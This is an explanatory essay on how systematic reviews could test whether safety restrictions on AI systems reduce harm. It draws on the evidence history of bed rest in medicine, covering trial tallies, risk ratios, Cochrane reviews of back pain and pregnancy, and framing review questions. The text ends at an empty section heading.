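# Testing whether safety restrictions on AI systems work: systematic reviews and the example of bed rest

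## Systematic reviews and the AI restrictions they would have to test

A systematic review collects all the research on one question using a method set in advance, judges its quality and sums up the results. Medical researchers have used such reviews for decades to find out which treatments work. Companies and governments now restrict what AI systems do, who may use them and how easily, mostly in the hope of preventing harm. The history of bed rest is a good reason to ask whether systematic reviews could show that these restrictions work, which is still an open question.

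Doctors prescribed bed rest for more than a century. As late as 2000, *Bed Rest Ineffective as Therapy*, a summary for family doctors, described it as traditional and frequently prescribed. Doctors reasoned that a sick or injured body recovers when it rests. Bed rest also seemed harmless, and they could order it without first showing that it helped. In *Bed rest*, Allen, Glasziou and Del Mar (1999) collected the trials and found no proven benefit and some harm.

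Restrictions on AI systems have much the same appeal as bed rest. Suppose a company stops its image service from editing photographs of real people, so that nobody can use it to make sexual images of someone without their consent. If fewer people can make such images, fewer should circulate. The measure looks safe, and the company can impose it overnight without a trial. But it may not reduce the number of people who find fake nudes of themselves online, because users who want these images may go to a service without the restriction. Researchers call this displacement. The restriction may also have drawbacks, for instance for people who only wanted to repair a family photograph. Unlike an illness, users can deliberately look for ways around a measure, so a plausible mechanism is, if anything, a weaker guide for AI than it was for bed rest.

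### From question to conclusion

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research, is the best-known producer of systematic reviews. Researchers founded it in 1993 and named it after Archie Cochrane, a British doctor who complained in 1979 that his profession had never organised a regular critical summary of its randomized trials. A review made under the organisation's rules is called a Cochrane review. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) mention reviews that confirmed a treatment works, such as corticosteroids for women at risk of giving birth early, and reviews that cast doubt on treatments in common use, such as a class of influenza drugs.

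A review begins with a question narrow enough to answer. "Do AI safeguards work?" is too broad because it doesn't specify a safeguard, a harm or the people the safeguard might protect. The reviewers then write a protocol, a plan for which studies to include, where to look for them and how to analyse them. They write it early because reviewers who already know the results can unintentionally define the question so that it excludes awkward studies. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) acknowledge in *Starting a review* that some knowledge of the studies is often inevitable, which is one reason they want the team to include specialists in method as well as in the subject.

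The reviewers then search as widely as they can, in every language and beyond published journals, because a study's results may affect whether anyone publishes it. At least two people independently choose the studies and copy out their numbers, so that each can catch the other's mistakes. They also check every study for bias, meaning a flaw that pushes its result in one direction. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine the numbers. Finally, they rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, according to how far a reader can trust the estimated effect. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) describes the table in which reviewers set out the size of each effect beside that rating.

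The result of a systematic review is more trustworthy than a single study or an expert's opinion. A single study may be small, distorted by chance, or confined to unusual people. An expert may have read dozens of studies, but nobody can check which ones the expert forgot or chose to leave out. A systematic review leaves a record that another team can follow and dispute. Cochrane also bars companies with an interest in the outcome from funding its reviews. That rule would matter a good deal for AI because developers hold much of the information about how people use their systems.

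The philosopher Jacob Stegenga has objected to the habit of placing combined trial results at the top of the scale of evidence, and John Worrall and Nancy Cartwright have questioned whether randomized trials belong so near the top. Timing is also a practical problem, because a full Cochrane review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, as Cumpston and colleagues acknowledge, and an AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Some teams now keep "living" reviews, which they update frequently or even continuously.

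### A small trial, worked through

Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for investment advice. Researchers randomly split them into two groups of 100. One group sees a fraud warning that they cannot skip, and the other sees no warning. Six months later, 10 people in the group without the warning have lost money to fraud, compared with 5 in the group that saw it.

This is a randomized trial, a study that assigns people or groups by chance to receive an intervention or a comparison. Random assignment tends to make the groups similar in other ways, such as how cautious, rich or gullible their members are. If their outcomes then differ by more than luck would explain, the warning is the likely cause.

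An observational study examines an intervention that the researchers did not assign. If the company had switched on the warning for every user in March, researchers could have compared losses before and after. But if the police had broken up a fraud ring in April, losses would have fallen anyway, and the researchers would have wrongly attributed the fall to the warning. Cochrane's reviewers therefore look first for randomized trials, and use other designs where trials are unlikely to exist, such as for rare side effects or large public health measures. Many AI restrictions resemble public health measures in this respect, because a company or government applies them to everybody at once.

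The risk ratio is the share of people harmed in one group divided by the share harmed in the other. Here it is 5/100 divided by 10/100, or 0.5, so people who saw the warning were half as likely to lose money. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio is hard to interpret unless you know the risk people faced to begin with. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, point out that a risk ratio of 0.75 could describe a fall in risk from 80% to 60%, or one from 4% to 3%.

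The halving is based on only 15 people who lost money, so the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, is wide. Statisticians calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where a halving and a doubling are equally far from no effect. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary by chance, is √(1/5 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100), or about 0.53. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the logarithm of 0.5. Converted back into ratios, it runs from about 0.18 to 1.41. The warning might therefore prevent about four fifths of the losses or increase them by about two fifths, so the trial leaves open whether it works.

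Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies, can help with exactly this problem. In its common form it is a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(Yᵢ × Wᵢ) / Σ(Wᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the effect in study i (for a risk ratio, its logarithm) and Wᵢ is that study's weight, usually 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Larger studies have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight. If three more trials of the warning gave the same figures, the pooled risk ratio would still be 0.5, but its confidence interval would narrow to between 0.30 and 0.84, which, unlike the interval from any one of the four trials, excludes 1.

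Calculating a pooled result is the easy part of a review. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) open *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* with a section headed "Do not start here!", and warn that pooled results can seriously mislead when reviewers neglect the flaws of the underlying studies. If fraud victims in all four trials had been too embarrassed to answer the researchers, the combined estimate would be precise but wrong.

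Researchers may also be tempted to avoid the six-month wait by counting how many people close the investment page after the warning appears, and treating that as a sign of fraud prevented. This count is a surrogate outcome, which is something measured in place of the harm itself. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?*, a guide for patients, describes a famous case in which a surrogate failed. A trial called CAST disproved doctors' belief that drugs against irregular heartbeats would lower the risk of sudden death. The belief had seemed medically sound because an irregular heartbeat raises that risk. In research on AI safety, a common surrogate is how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

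### Three kinds of restriction

A capability restriction stops an AI system from doing something or makes it worse at it. For example, developers train current chatbots to refuse harmful requests and to resist users who try to trick them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this training among technical safeguards. Staged access means releasing an AI system to a few users first and to more later, under conditions. For example, a developer may give a powerful new model to selected security specialists before the public can use it. Mandatory friction is a delay, warning, confirmation or extra step that the user cannot skip. An everyday example is requiring an AI agent that shops online to wait for its user to approve each payment.

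One service could use any of the three. A company worried about sexual images of real people could remove the function that edits their photographs, which would be a capability restriction. It could instead open the function to a small group of verified users and watch how they use it before admitting more. Or it could let everyone use the function but require them to confirm that the person in the picture has agreed. These measures would probably fail in different ways. Determined users may find wording that gets past a block, the early users of a staged release may be better behaved than later ones, and people may click on a confirmation without reading it. A review that averaged the results of all three as "safeguards" would not show how well each one works.

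### What it means to say that a restriction works

People who say that a restriction works may mean that it is in place, that it changes what the system does, or that it reduces harm in the world. These claims need different evidence, because a restriction can be in place without changing the system's behavior, or change that behavior without reducing harm.

A published policy is not enough to show that a restriction is in place. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines the safety policy that OpenAI issued in April 2025 and separates the policy's claims from the company's commitments. The policy allowed the chief executive to override safety recommendations, so a reviewer who counted OpenAI as "restricted" because of it might have been studying a restriction that nobody had applied. For the image service, a reviewer would similarly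 have to check whether the block covers the website and the paid version as well as the phone app.

Researchers can test whether a restriction changes what the system does, for example by sending the image service a thousand requests to undress someone in a photograph and counting how many succeed. Safeguards that are in place can still do badly on such tests. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a systematic review of 100 studies, cites a 2025 test of moderation systems on conversations between young people and generative AI. Even the strongest system missed roughly one in three risky interactions.

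Even if it had missed none, nobody would know whether young people came to less harm, because the test measured only detection and not what happens afterward. The review therefore calls for researchers to examine whether evaluations measure protection from harm or only the performance of a component. For the image service, evidence of reduced harm would have to compare how many of the people in the photographs became the subject of a sexual image, made with any service, before and after the restriction or with and without it. The restriction could score perfectly on a thousand test requests without changing that number.

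### Evidence synthesis in AI policy

Health policy has established procedures for deciding whether evidence is credible and for combining studies that disagree. In AI policy, both were still at an early stage in July 2025. The closest thing to a common assessment was the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition drew on 96 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. It followed the model of the United Nations' climate panel rather than that of Cochrane. The experts chose sources using their own judgement of originality, impact and openness about methods. This is a reasonable way to survey a whole field, but it is not designed to estimate the effect of one restriction on one harm.

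In October 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, take on forming that consensus. In December 2025, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* applied a rapid form of systematic search to 13 documents and extracted 831 distinct measures against AI risks, which it sorted into four categories. The result was a catalogue of proposals, comparable to a list of every treatment doctors had recommended that doesn't record whether the patients recovered. The review of research on young people went further in October 2026 by collecting empirical studies and identifying safeguards that remain untested, but it also maps a field without estimating an effect.

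A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the overall effectiveness of current safeguards as uncertain, partly because there are few shared ways to measure how they perform in real use. The February 2026 edition again described the evidence on real-world effectiveness as limited, and added that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

No institution has taken the place in AI regulation that Cochrane holds in medicine. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US federal agencies, still lists the lack of a single body able to form expert consensus among the difficulties of regulating AI. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who bring evidence that narrows the choice towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens it. A regulator who depends on such submissions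 sees the studies that somebody had a reason to send, whereas systematic reviewers plan their search before they know what they will find.

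## How bed rest was tested and what the trials showed

The 1999 review of bed rest began when Chris Allen, a medical student completing the third year of a graduate course, questioned whether lying in bed helps patients recover, according to the University of Queensland's (1999) announcement of the results. Paul Glasziou and Chris Del Mar, of the university's centre for general practice, encouraged him to search for evidence. The belief in bed rest goes back to Hippocrates, but it already had critics. *Beware of Recommending Bed Rest for Most Illnesses* (Walling, 2000) repeats a 1944 warning that bed rest is "a highly unphysiologic and definitely hazardous form of therapy". By the 1990s, evidence of side effects such as blood clots had persuaded doctors to order shorter periods of rest, but had not led to a serious challenge to the treatment itself.

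### From 2,000 abstracts to 39 trials

Allen and his colleagues searched the Cochrane Library and MEDLINE, a database of medical journals, for trials published between January 1966 and June 1998. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination, which appraised published systematic reviews, lists their search terms. Besides "bed rest" and "bedrest", they used "recumben*" (the asterisk matches any ending, as in "recumbent"), "expectant", "early ambulat*", "early activation" and "early discharge". They needed these extra terms because a trial of getting patients up sooner also tests bed rest, even if the phrase never appears in it. They also followed up references and searched their own collections of papers. The first search produced more than 2,000 abstracts, from which they kept 39 randomized trials with 5,777 patients.

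The reviewers accepted a trial only if both groups stayed in the same setting, such as a hospital or their homes, and received the same drugs, surgery and physical therapy. Only the amount of rest could differ. They accepted trials of early discharge only if both groups stayed in hospital during the comparison. The rule matters because a patient who goes home also eats different food, sees fewer nurses and is exposed to fewer hospital infections, and any of these could affect recovery.

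Twenty-four of the trials tested rest as a precaution after a medical procedure. In nine of these, the procedure was cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart, and in ten it involved putting a needle into the spine. The other 15 tested rest as a treatment for conditions such as back pain, heart attacks, tuberculosis, hepatitis and complications of pregnancy.

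Many of these trials compared more rest with less, and few patients had no rest at all. After catheterisation, for example, the patients who got up early still lay down for two to six hours. The trials suggested that two and a half hours of rest were enough after a thin catheter and four after a thicker one. This doesn't mean that patients could have got up immediately.

### The tally of outcomes

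The reviewers listed the outcomes from each trial without calculating an overall effect. For each outcome, they noted whether patients did better or worse with rest and whether the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

| Use of bed rest | Trials | Outcomes better with rest | Of these, significant | Outcomes worse with rest | Of these, significant |
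|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a procedure | 24 | 7 | 0 | 26 | 8 or 9 |
| As a treatment | 15 | 6 | 0 | 25 | 8 or 9 |
| Total | 39 | 13 | 0 | 51 | 17 or 18 |

*Bed Rest Ineffective as Therapy* lists most of the significant harms. Patients who rested had more nausea after a lumbar puncture, more headaches after spinal anaesthesia and more dizziness after radiculography, an X-ray of the nerve roots in the spine. They had more bruising and pain after catheterisation, and their bowels took longer to return to normal after stomach surgery. Patients with back pain were more disabled on the first day, those with hepatitis took longer to recover, and heart attack patients developed more blood clots in their veins. Women who stayed in bed during labour had weaker contractions, a longer first stage, more painkillers and more assisted deliveries. Five minutes after birth, their babies had lower Apgar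 scores, which rate a newborn's condition.

The tally looks like strong evidence against bed rest. If bed rest had no effect, each outcome would be about as likely to favour rest as to count against it, like a coin toss. The chance of 13 or fewer heads in 64 tosses is about one in a million.

But that calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, and they aren't. All five of the harms in labour came from a single trial. Weak contractions make labour longer, and a longer labour tends to mean more painkillers and more help with the delivery. If chance had put more of the difficult births in the resting group, all five outcomes would probably have looked worse, so they don't amount to five separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that, with such links, the 64 outcomes contained only as much information as 16 independent ones, with 3 better and 13 worse. The chance of a split at least that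 lopsided would be about 1 in 94, which is still unlikely but about ten thousand times more likely than one in a million.

The reviewers reported every outcome with a significant difference, but only the main outcomes among those without one. This makes the share of significant results look larger than it was. But it can't explain why every significant result went against bed rest, because the reviewers would have reported a significant benefit too.

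A tally also ignores how large and how serious each effect is. A spell of dizziness counts as much as a blood clot, and a trial with 30 patients counts as much as one with 500. It also mixes illnesses that have little in common, and the results in labour are almost no guide to tuberculosis, for which the reviewers had one trial. I would not expect a treatment that broadly helps people to produce 51 bad outcomes and 13 good ones, so the tally is a strong reason to stop assuming that rest works. But it is a poor guide to whether rest helps or harms people with a particular illness, and it gives no risk ratios. Reviews of AI research could easily repeat the problem. If a team sends an image service ten kinds of forbidden request and reports ten success rates, a reviewer who counts each rate as a separate result is counting the same experiment ten times.

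### Fifteen conditions or seventeen

The *Lancet*, a medical journal, published the 1999 review. Cochrane did not produce it, but it is easy to mistake for a Cochrane review because its search included the Cochrane Library and Cochrane later published several reviews of bed rest.

Accounts also differ on how many conditions the review covered. *Bed rest* gives 15 in its abstract. The figure of 17, which later accounts have repeated, comes from *Bed Rest Ineffective as Therapy*, which lists nine procedures and eight illnesses. The two counts would agree if *Bed rest* treated lumbar puncture, spinal anaesthesia and radiculography as one condition, since all three involve a needle in the spine. This is a guess, because neither text explains its count.

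The same summary lists 16 trials of rest as a treatment but gives the total as 15. The extra one is probably a trial in pregnancy or labour, because the summary lists four of those and the Centre for Reviews and Dissemination counts three.

The number of significant harms also varies. The abstract has 8 after procedures and 9 in illnesses, the summary has 9 and 8, and both Walling and the York centre have 9 and 9. The summary includes a harm after stomach surgery that is missing from the abstract's list of affected procedures, and the abstract includes high blood pressure in pregnancy, which is missing from the summary's list of harms. Counting both would give 9 and 9, so I suspect each text left one out. These differences don't change the conclusion, but they show the risk of relying on a summary of a review instead of the review itself.

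### What the York reviewers criticised

The York centre advised readers to treat the conclusions with caution. It said that only one author chose the trials and only one copied out the data, with no second person to check, although in its commentary it also criticised the authors for not reporting who did this work. The search covered only published trials, and it was unclear whether the authors had left out trials in some languages.

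A more serious weakness is that the review did not report any assessment of the trials' quality. If hospital staff had guessed which group the next patient would join and steered sicker patients towards bed rest, rest would have looked harmful, and that trial would have counted as much as a sound one.

The reviewers did not pool the results because the strictness and length of rest varied too much, even among trials of the same illness. Later trials also varied widely. *Impact of Physical Activity Interventions on High-Risk Pregnancies* (Silva-Jose, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) covers nine trials in pregnancy. In a Portuguese trial, women on bed rest had to use a bedpan. In an American one, researchers advised women to rest for an hour three times a day. An average of the two results would not describe the effect of either treatment.

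### Back pain

Cochrane's reviewers have since examined single conditions, which avoids mixing unrelated illnesses and often lets them estimate the size of an effect. Their clearest evidence is on back pain. *Bed rest for acute low-back pain and sciatica* (2004) covered 11 trials with 1,963 patients. People with acute back pain who were advised to rest had slightly more pain than those advised to stay active (standardised mean difference 0.22, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41).

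Researchers use the standardised mean difference to combine trials that measured pain on different scales. It is the gap between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. The difference was 0.22 for pain and 0.29 for everyday functioning, both in favour of staying active. If pain scores had a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 0.22 would be a gap of about 4 points, which many patients would hardly notice. For people with sciatica, pain that runs down the leg, staying active rather than resting in bed made little or no difference. Seven days in bed were no better than two or three.

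Cochrane later merged this review with another on advice to stay active. The merged review, *Advice to rest in bed versus advice to stay active*, covers 10 trials with 1,923 people, but its main estimates for back pain come from only two trials with 401 people. The reviewers found no new trials and the estimates stayed the same, but they rated the quality of the evidence as moderate, whereas the earlier team had rated it high. Such ratings depend partly on the reviewers' judgement.

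In 2025 Cochrane's *Non-pharmacological and non-surgical treatments for low back pain in adults* brought together 31 reviews of 27 kinds of treatment and concluded that advice to stay active "probably" reduces pain in the short term compared with advice to rest. A summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians gives the difference as 0.22. Doctors therefore have a small but fairly consistent reason to tell people with back pain to keep moving.

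### High blood pressure in pregnancy

The evidence in pregnancy is much less clear, and some of it favours rest. Cochrane's *Bed rest with or without hospitalisation for hypertension during pregnancy* included four small trials with 449 women. Two trials (145 women) compared strict rest with some rest in hospital and detected no difference. The other two (304 women) compared some rest in hospital with normal activity at home.

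One trial in the second pair had 218 women, and those who rested did better. The risk ratio was 0.58 for severe high blood pressure (interval 0.38 to 0.89) and 0.53 for preterm birth, meaning birth before 37 weeks (interval 0.29 to 0.99). Taken at face value, these results mean that rest prevented more than 40% of the cases of severe high blood pressure and almost half of the preterm births.

The details make this result less convincing. It appears from Silva-Jose and colleagues' list of trials that the result comes from one that Crowther and colleagues ran in Zimbabwe and published in 1992. The women who rested were in hospital, where they could walk around the ward, while the others carried on as usual at home. Closer monitoring or better meals in hospital could therefore have produced the benefit. The trial was published within the period of the 1999 review's search, but it would not have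 qualified because both groups had to be in the same setting. That rule may be one reason why the review reports no significant benefits.

The trial's groups did not differ significantly in deaths of babies around birth, severe pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure) or the number of unusually small babies, according to MDedge's *Bed Rest for Hypertension in Pregnancy*, a news report on the Cochrane review. The confidence interval for preterm birth only just excluded 1, and when researchers test many outcomes, one or two are likely to look significant by chance.

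Cochrane's reviewers asked for larger trials and advised against routine rest, partly because women seemed to dislike it. In a trial of 86 women, those who had rested were three times as likely to say they would not choose the same care again. Even so, a guideline from the Canadian society of obstetricians suggested that rest in hospital may be useful for some of these women, according to *Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy*, a comparison of guidelines from several countries.

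The overview *Prevention of Preeclampsia* includes two even smaller trials that also favoured rest. In one, of 32 women with normal blood pressure, resting for at least four hours a day seemed to cut the risk of pre-eclampsia by 95%. An effect that large is hard to believe from so few women, and the confidence interval ran from almost complete prevention to a reduction of 17%. In the other, of 74 women, the treatment group rested for half an hour a day and also took soy protein, calcium and a fatty acid, so nobody can tell whether any benefit came from the rest or the supplements.

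### Preterm birth, twins and triplets

Doctors began to prescribe rest to prevent preterm birth because observational studies had linked hard physical work to early delivery. Cochrane's *Bed rest in singleton pregnancies for preventing preterm birth* found one trial with usable data, on 1,266 women. Of those whose doctors prescribed rest at home, 7.9% gave birth early, compared with 8.5% of the others. The risk ratio was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.37, so rest might reduce early births by as much as 38% or increase them by as much as 37%. The reviewers concluded that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the practice.

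A later observational study found the opposite pattern from the ones that had inspired the treatment. Zemet, Schiff and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of physical activity in pregnant women with sonographic short cervix*, gave activity trackers to 49 women at high risk of giving birth early. Those who gave birth early had walked less, with a median of 3,576 steps a day compared with 4,554 for the rest. Steps did not differ significantly between women who gave birth before 34 weeks and those who gave birth later. The study does not show that walking prevents early birth. Women with worse symptoms may have walked less because they felt unwell, just as women with hard physical jobs may differ from others in income, diet and health.

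Cochrane's *Bed rest with and without hospitalisation* found six trials with a total of 636 women expecting more than one baby. Strict rest in hospital made no clear difference to births before 34 weeks (risk ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.58), but the babies of the women who rested were 137 grams heavier on average. Silva-Jose and colleagues found the opposite in the high-risk pregnancies they studied, where the babies of the more active women were 143 grams heavier. Both weight differences were statistically significant.

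Differences between countries may explain part of this conflict. In 2019, Matenchuk and colleagues pooled 14 studies with 2,608 women and found little difference overall. But in developed countries, rest appeared to double the risk of a very premature birth, with a risk ratio of 2.07 (interval 1.15 to 3.73), according to a summary from Skyscape, a publisher of medical references. In trials in Zimbabwe in the 1980s and 1990s, rest did not affect when women gave birth, and the babies of women who rested were 100 grams heavier. In the University of Alberta's *Bedrest for high risk pregnancies may be linked to premature birth* (2019), Matenchuk says that the two sets of trials probably should not have been combined. A colleague suggests that the women's nutrition and usual level of activity may have differed. Rest could plausibly help women who would otherwise have done heavy work on too little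 food, even if it would do nothing for office workers.

### No proven benefit and proven lack of benefit

Cochrane's review *Bed rest during pregnancy for preventing miscarriage* found two trials, with 84 women in total. Women who rested were about one and a half times as likely to miscarry (risk ratio 1.54). The confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 2.58, so rest might prevent 8% of miscarriages, or it might increase them to more than two and a half times the usual number.

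Rest has no proven benefit here, but the trials proved neither that it is ineffective nor that it causes miscarriages. The reviewers called the analysis inconclusive and gave the small number of women as a main reason.

A larger trial could have separated these possibilities. With 2,100 women, 25 times as many, the confidence interval would have been about one fifth as wide on the logarithmic scale, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If the women had miscarried in the same proportions, the interval would have run from about 1.39 to 1.71, which would have been strong evidence of harm. If the ratio had been 1, the interval would have run from about 0.90 to 1.11, which would have ruled out all but a small effect in either direction.

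Larger trials would not have solved every problem. Some of the women who did not rest received injections of a pregnancy hormone, and rest looked worst when compared with this group, with a risk ratio for miscarriage of 2.50. If the hormone prevented miscarriages, rest would look harmful in this comparison even if rest had no effect.

Trials come close to proving that longer bed rest does not prevent headaches after a lumbar puncture (a needle in the spine), which is a firmer conclusion than anyone could draw about miscarriage. BestBETs' *Bedrest after lumbar puncture*, a short summary of evidence for doctors, reports a 2001 analysis of 16 trials with 2,211 patients. Headaches affected 392 of the 1,128 patients who rested for longer (35%) and 337 of the 1,083 who got up immediately or after a short rest (31%). Pooling the patients as if they had all been in one large trial, which is cruder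 than a proper meta-analysis, gives a risk ratio of 1.12, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.26. At best, longer rest might prevent about 1% of headaches, and it may well cause some.

"No significant effect" can describe both of these results, so readers need the interval to tell them apart. They will also need it for studies of AI restrictions. Suppose researchers follow 84 people after an image service stops editing photographs of real people, and find no significant change in how many of them appear in fake nudes. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this result about whether the restriction works, but both critics and supporters of the restriction could cite it.

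### Harms that the trials did not measure

The pregnancy trials provide weak evidence about the harms of bed rest as well as its benefits. None of the trials with twins and triplets reported on blood clots or the women's mental health. The trials on high blood pressure did not address side effects, and Cochrane makes the same criticism of the miscarriage trials in a summary for doctors. Researchers designed these trials to find out whether rest helped the pregnancy, and they seem to have assumed it was safe.

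The evidence of harm in pregnancy therefore comes mainly from other kinds of study. Zemet and colleagues cite one in which pregnant women on bed rest were 19 times as likely to develop a blood clot, with an interval from 5 to 80. In another study they cite, pregnant women on bed rest lost 4.6% of their spongy bone, compared with 1.5% in those who moved about. Doctors tend to prescribe rest to women who are already ill, so the illness may explain some of the difference in clots. The wide interval also suggests that there were few cases. Still, studies of people who are not pregnant have found that muscles shrink after about five days in bed, so it is plausible that bed rest also harms pregnant women.

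Fertility treatment provides more direct evidence. *Live Birth Rate Following Bed Rest Versus Early Mobilization After Embryo Transfer* combined three studies of women who either rested or got up soon after a doctor placed an embryo in the womb. Of those who rested, 18.7% became pregnant, compared with 25.3% of the others. Bed rest looked harmless, but it may have prevented some pregnancies.

### The trial that recruited seven women

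Some of the gaps remain because trials are hard to run. Dodd and Crowther (2005), in *Hospitalisation for bed rest for women with a triplet pregnancy*, describe a trial they had to abandon after recruiting seven women between 1996 and 2003. They wanted to find out whether a hospital stay from week 24 to week 30 would prevent early births. They had calculated that they needed 52 women to detect a fall in births before 37 weeks from 100% to 80%, and 400 to detect a fall in births before 34 weeks from 44% to 30%.

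Triplets are rare, so Dodd and Crowther needed many hospitals to take part. Several had ethical approval, but all seven women in the trial came from the coordinating hospital. Dodd and Crowther had failed to get funding for the collaboration, and they suspected that without money or other reward, busy doctors at the other hospitals had no time to recruit patients.

Dodd and Crowther combined their seven women with 19 from the only earlier trial, which Crowther had also led. For births before 37 weeks, the risk ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.09, which did not rule out the possibility that rest prevented two fifths of these births. They acknowledged that 26 women were too few to detect such differences reliably, but still concluded that the results "suggest no benefit". The miscarriage review avoided this mistake. Dodd and Crowther's recommendation against routine rest is easier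 to defend, because a long hospital stay separates women from their families and should be shown to help before doctors order it.

The paper also contains apparent copying errors. In the text, two of the three women in the hospital group gave birth before 34 weeks, but in the table all three did. Another table gives identical risk ratios and intervals for three pairs of unrelated outcomes, such as high blood pressure in the mother and a low Apgar score in the baby. A reviewer copying these numbers alone and in a hurry could easily repeat the errors.

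### Why doctors still prescribe rest

Doctors were slow to act even on good evidence. The University of Queensland noted that in 1998, 80% of neurological units in England still insisted on bed rest after a spinal puncture, 17 years after researchers had published evidence that it had no value.

The practice has lasted much longer in pregnancy. About 95% of obstetricians report recommending bed rest for some purpose, according to Zemet and colleagues, and 18% of pregnant women in the United States spend part of their pregnancy on it. Palacio and Mottola (2023), in *Activity Restriction and Hospitalization in Pregnancy*, report that up to 87% of North American clinicians prescribe it for high-risk pregnancies. They also describe a hospital department where doctors restricted the activity of about a third of high-risk patients despite a policy against doing so.

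Ignorance of the evidence doesn't fully explain this. Palacio and Mottola cite a survey of American specialists in high-risk pregnancy. Most said they would recommend rest to women in danger of giving birth early, although they believed it had little or no benefit. Doctors often have nothing better to offer these women, and it must be hard to tell a frightened patient to go home and carry on as usual.

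Everyday experience is also unlikely to correct the habit of prescribing bed rest. In the large trial on preterm birth, about 92% of women reached 37 weeks, whether or not they rested. A doctor who prescribed rest to every patient would have seen it appear to work more than nine times in ten. A company that blocks the editing of photographs could be misled in the same way, because most people would never become the subject of a fake nude even without the block.

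Palacio and Mottola argue that doctors should use bed rest in pregnancy only as part of a formal trial. Dodd and Crowther had similarly argued that when nobody knows whether a treatment works, the most ethical response is to offer the patient a place in a trial. Few new trials have followed. Cochrane's teams last searched for trials of bed rest for back pain in 2009, for high blood pressure and miscarriage in 2010, for preterm birth in 2014, and for twins and triplets in 2016. The reviews based on those searches are still Cochrane's current versions.

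### What made the record possible

This record has gaps, but it exists because bed rest is unusually easy to test. A doctor can tell one patient to stay in bed and the next to get up, and neither patient's treatment has much effect on the other. Results come quickly, since a headache after a spinal puncture appears within days and a birth within months. The staff caring for the patients can count both. Patients also usually do as their doctors say. Palacio and Mottola mention a study in which every woman whose doctor restricted her activity complied.

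It also helped that nobody owned bed rest, so no manufacturer could withhold unfavourable results or refuse researchers access to patients. Trials from different decades tested roughly the same thing, because bed rest itself changed little between 1966 and 1998, even if the care around it did. Doctors who doubted the treatment had been running trials of it long before Allen, a student, searched two databases and found 39.

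A restriction on an image service has few of these advantages, because it usually covers all users at once and some will try to get around it. Most of the people it is meant to protect are not the company's customers, and they may not find out for months that somebody has made a sexual image of them.

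## Writing a question about a restriction that a review can answer

A review question has four parts: a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. Medical researchers abbreviate these as PICO. *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) advises reviewers to state their aim in one sentence that begins "To assess the effects of" and names the intervention, the problem and the people. Reviewers later use the same parts to decide which studies to include, so a vague part will let in studies that tested different things.

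The table below fills in the parts for one restriction of each kind. Outcomes have two rows because Cochrane requires reviewers to consider a treatment's harms as well as its benefits.

| Part of the question | Capability restriction | Staged access | Mandatory friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A filter blocks a chatbot's answers about dangerous pathogens | Vetted security specialists get a model that is good at hacking three months before the public | A shopping agent waits for its user to approve each payment |
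| Population | Everyone an outbreak could reach, and biologists who use the chatbot | Organisations that hackers could attack | Users of the agent |
| Comparison | The same chatbot without the filter | Release to everyone on the same day | The same agent, paying without approval |
| Harm it should prevent | Illness from a pathogen that someone made with the chatbot's help | Successful break-ins | Money lost to fraud or mistaken purchases |
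| Harm it may cause | Delays to legitimate research | Break-ins at organisations whose staff had to wait for the model | Lost time and missed purchases |

Some of these questions are much easier to answer than others. Shoppers can report within weeks whether an agent wasted their money. Outbreaks that began with a chatbot's help would be so rare that no study could compare their frequency with and without the filter. Reviewers would have to accept a surrogate outcome for the question about outbreaks or leave it open.

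### Whose harm counts

Users of a shopping agent lose money when it goes wrong, so researchers can recruit users and follow them. A study of an image service's users could measure how many dislike a restriction, but it would miss most of the people in the photographs.

Reviewers could instead choose everyone the service might affect, but most of these people face little risk. Suppose that in one year 1 in 1,000 people and 1 in 100 teenage girls become the subject of a fake nude, and that a restriction halves both figures. The risk ratio is 0.5 in both groups, but the restriction prevents 5 cases per 10,000 people and 50 per 10,000 teenage girls, and the larger difference is far easier to detect.

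Cochrane accepts a narrower population if there is a sound reason for it. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies*, warn against choosing a group merely because it interests the reviewers. A review of restrictions on fake nudes would have a sound reason to study only women and girls, because the images disproportionately show them. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, report that DeepNude, an early "undressing" app, could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. A review could instead include everyone and report the results for women and girls separately.

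The reviewers also need a rule for studies that only partly match their population. For example, reviewers interested in children under 16 may find a study of pupils aged 12 to 18. They could accept it if most of the pupils are under 16, but they should set this rule before they see the study's results.

### How strict the restriction is

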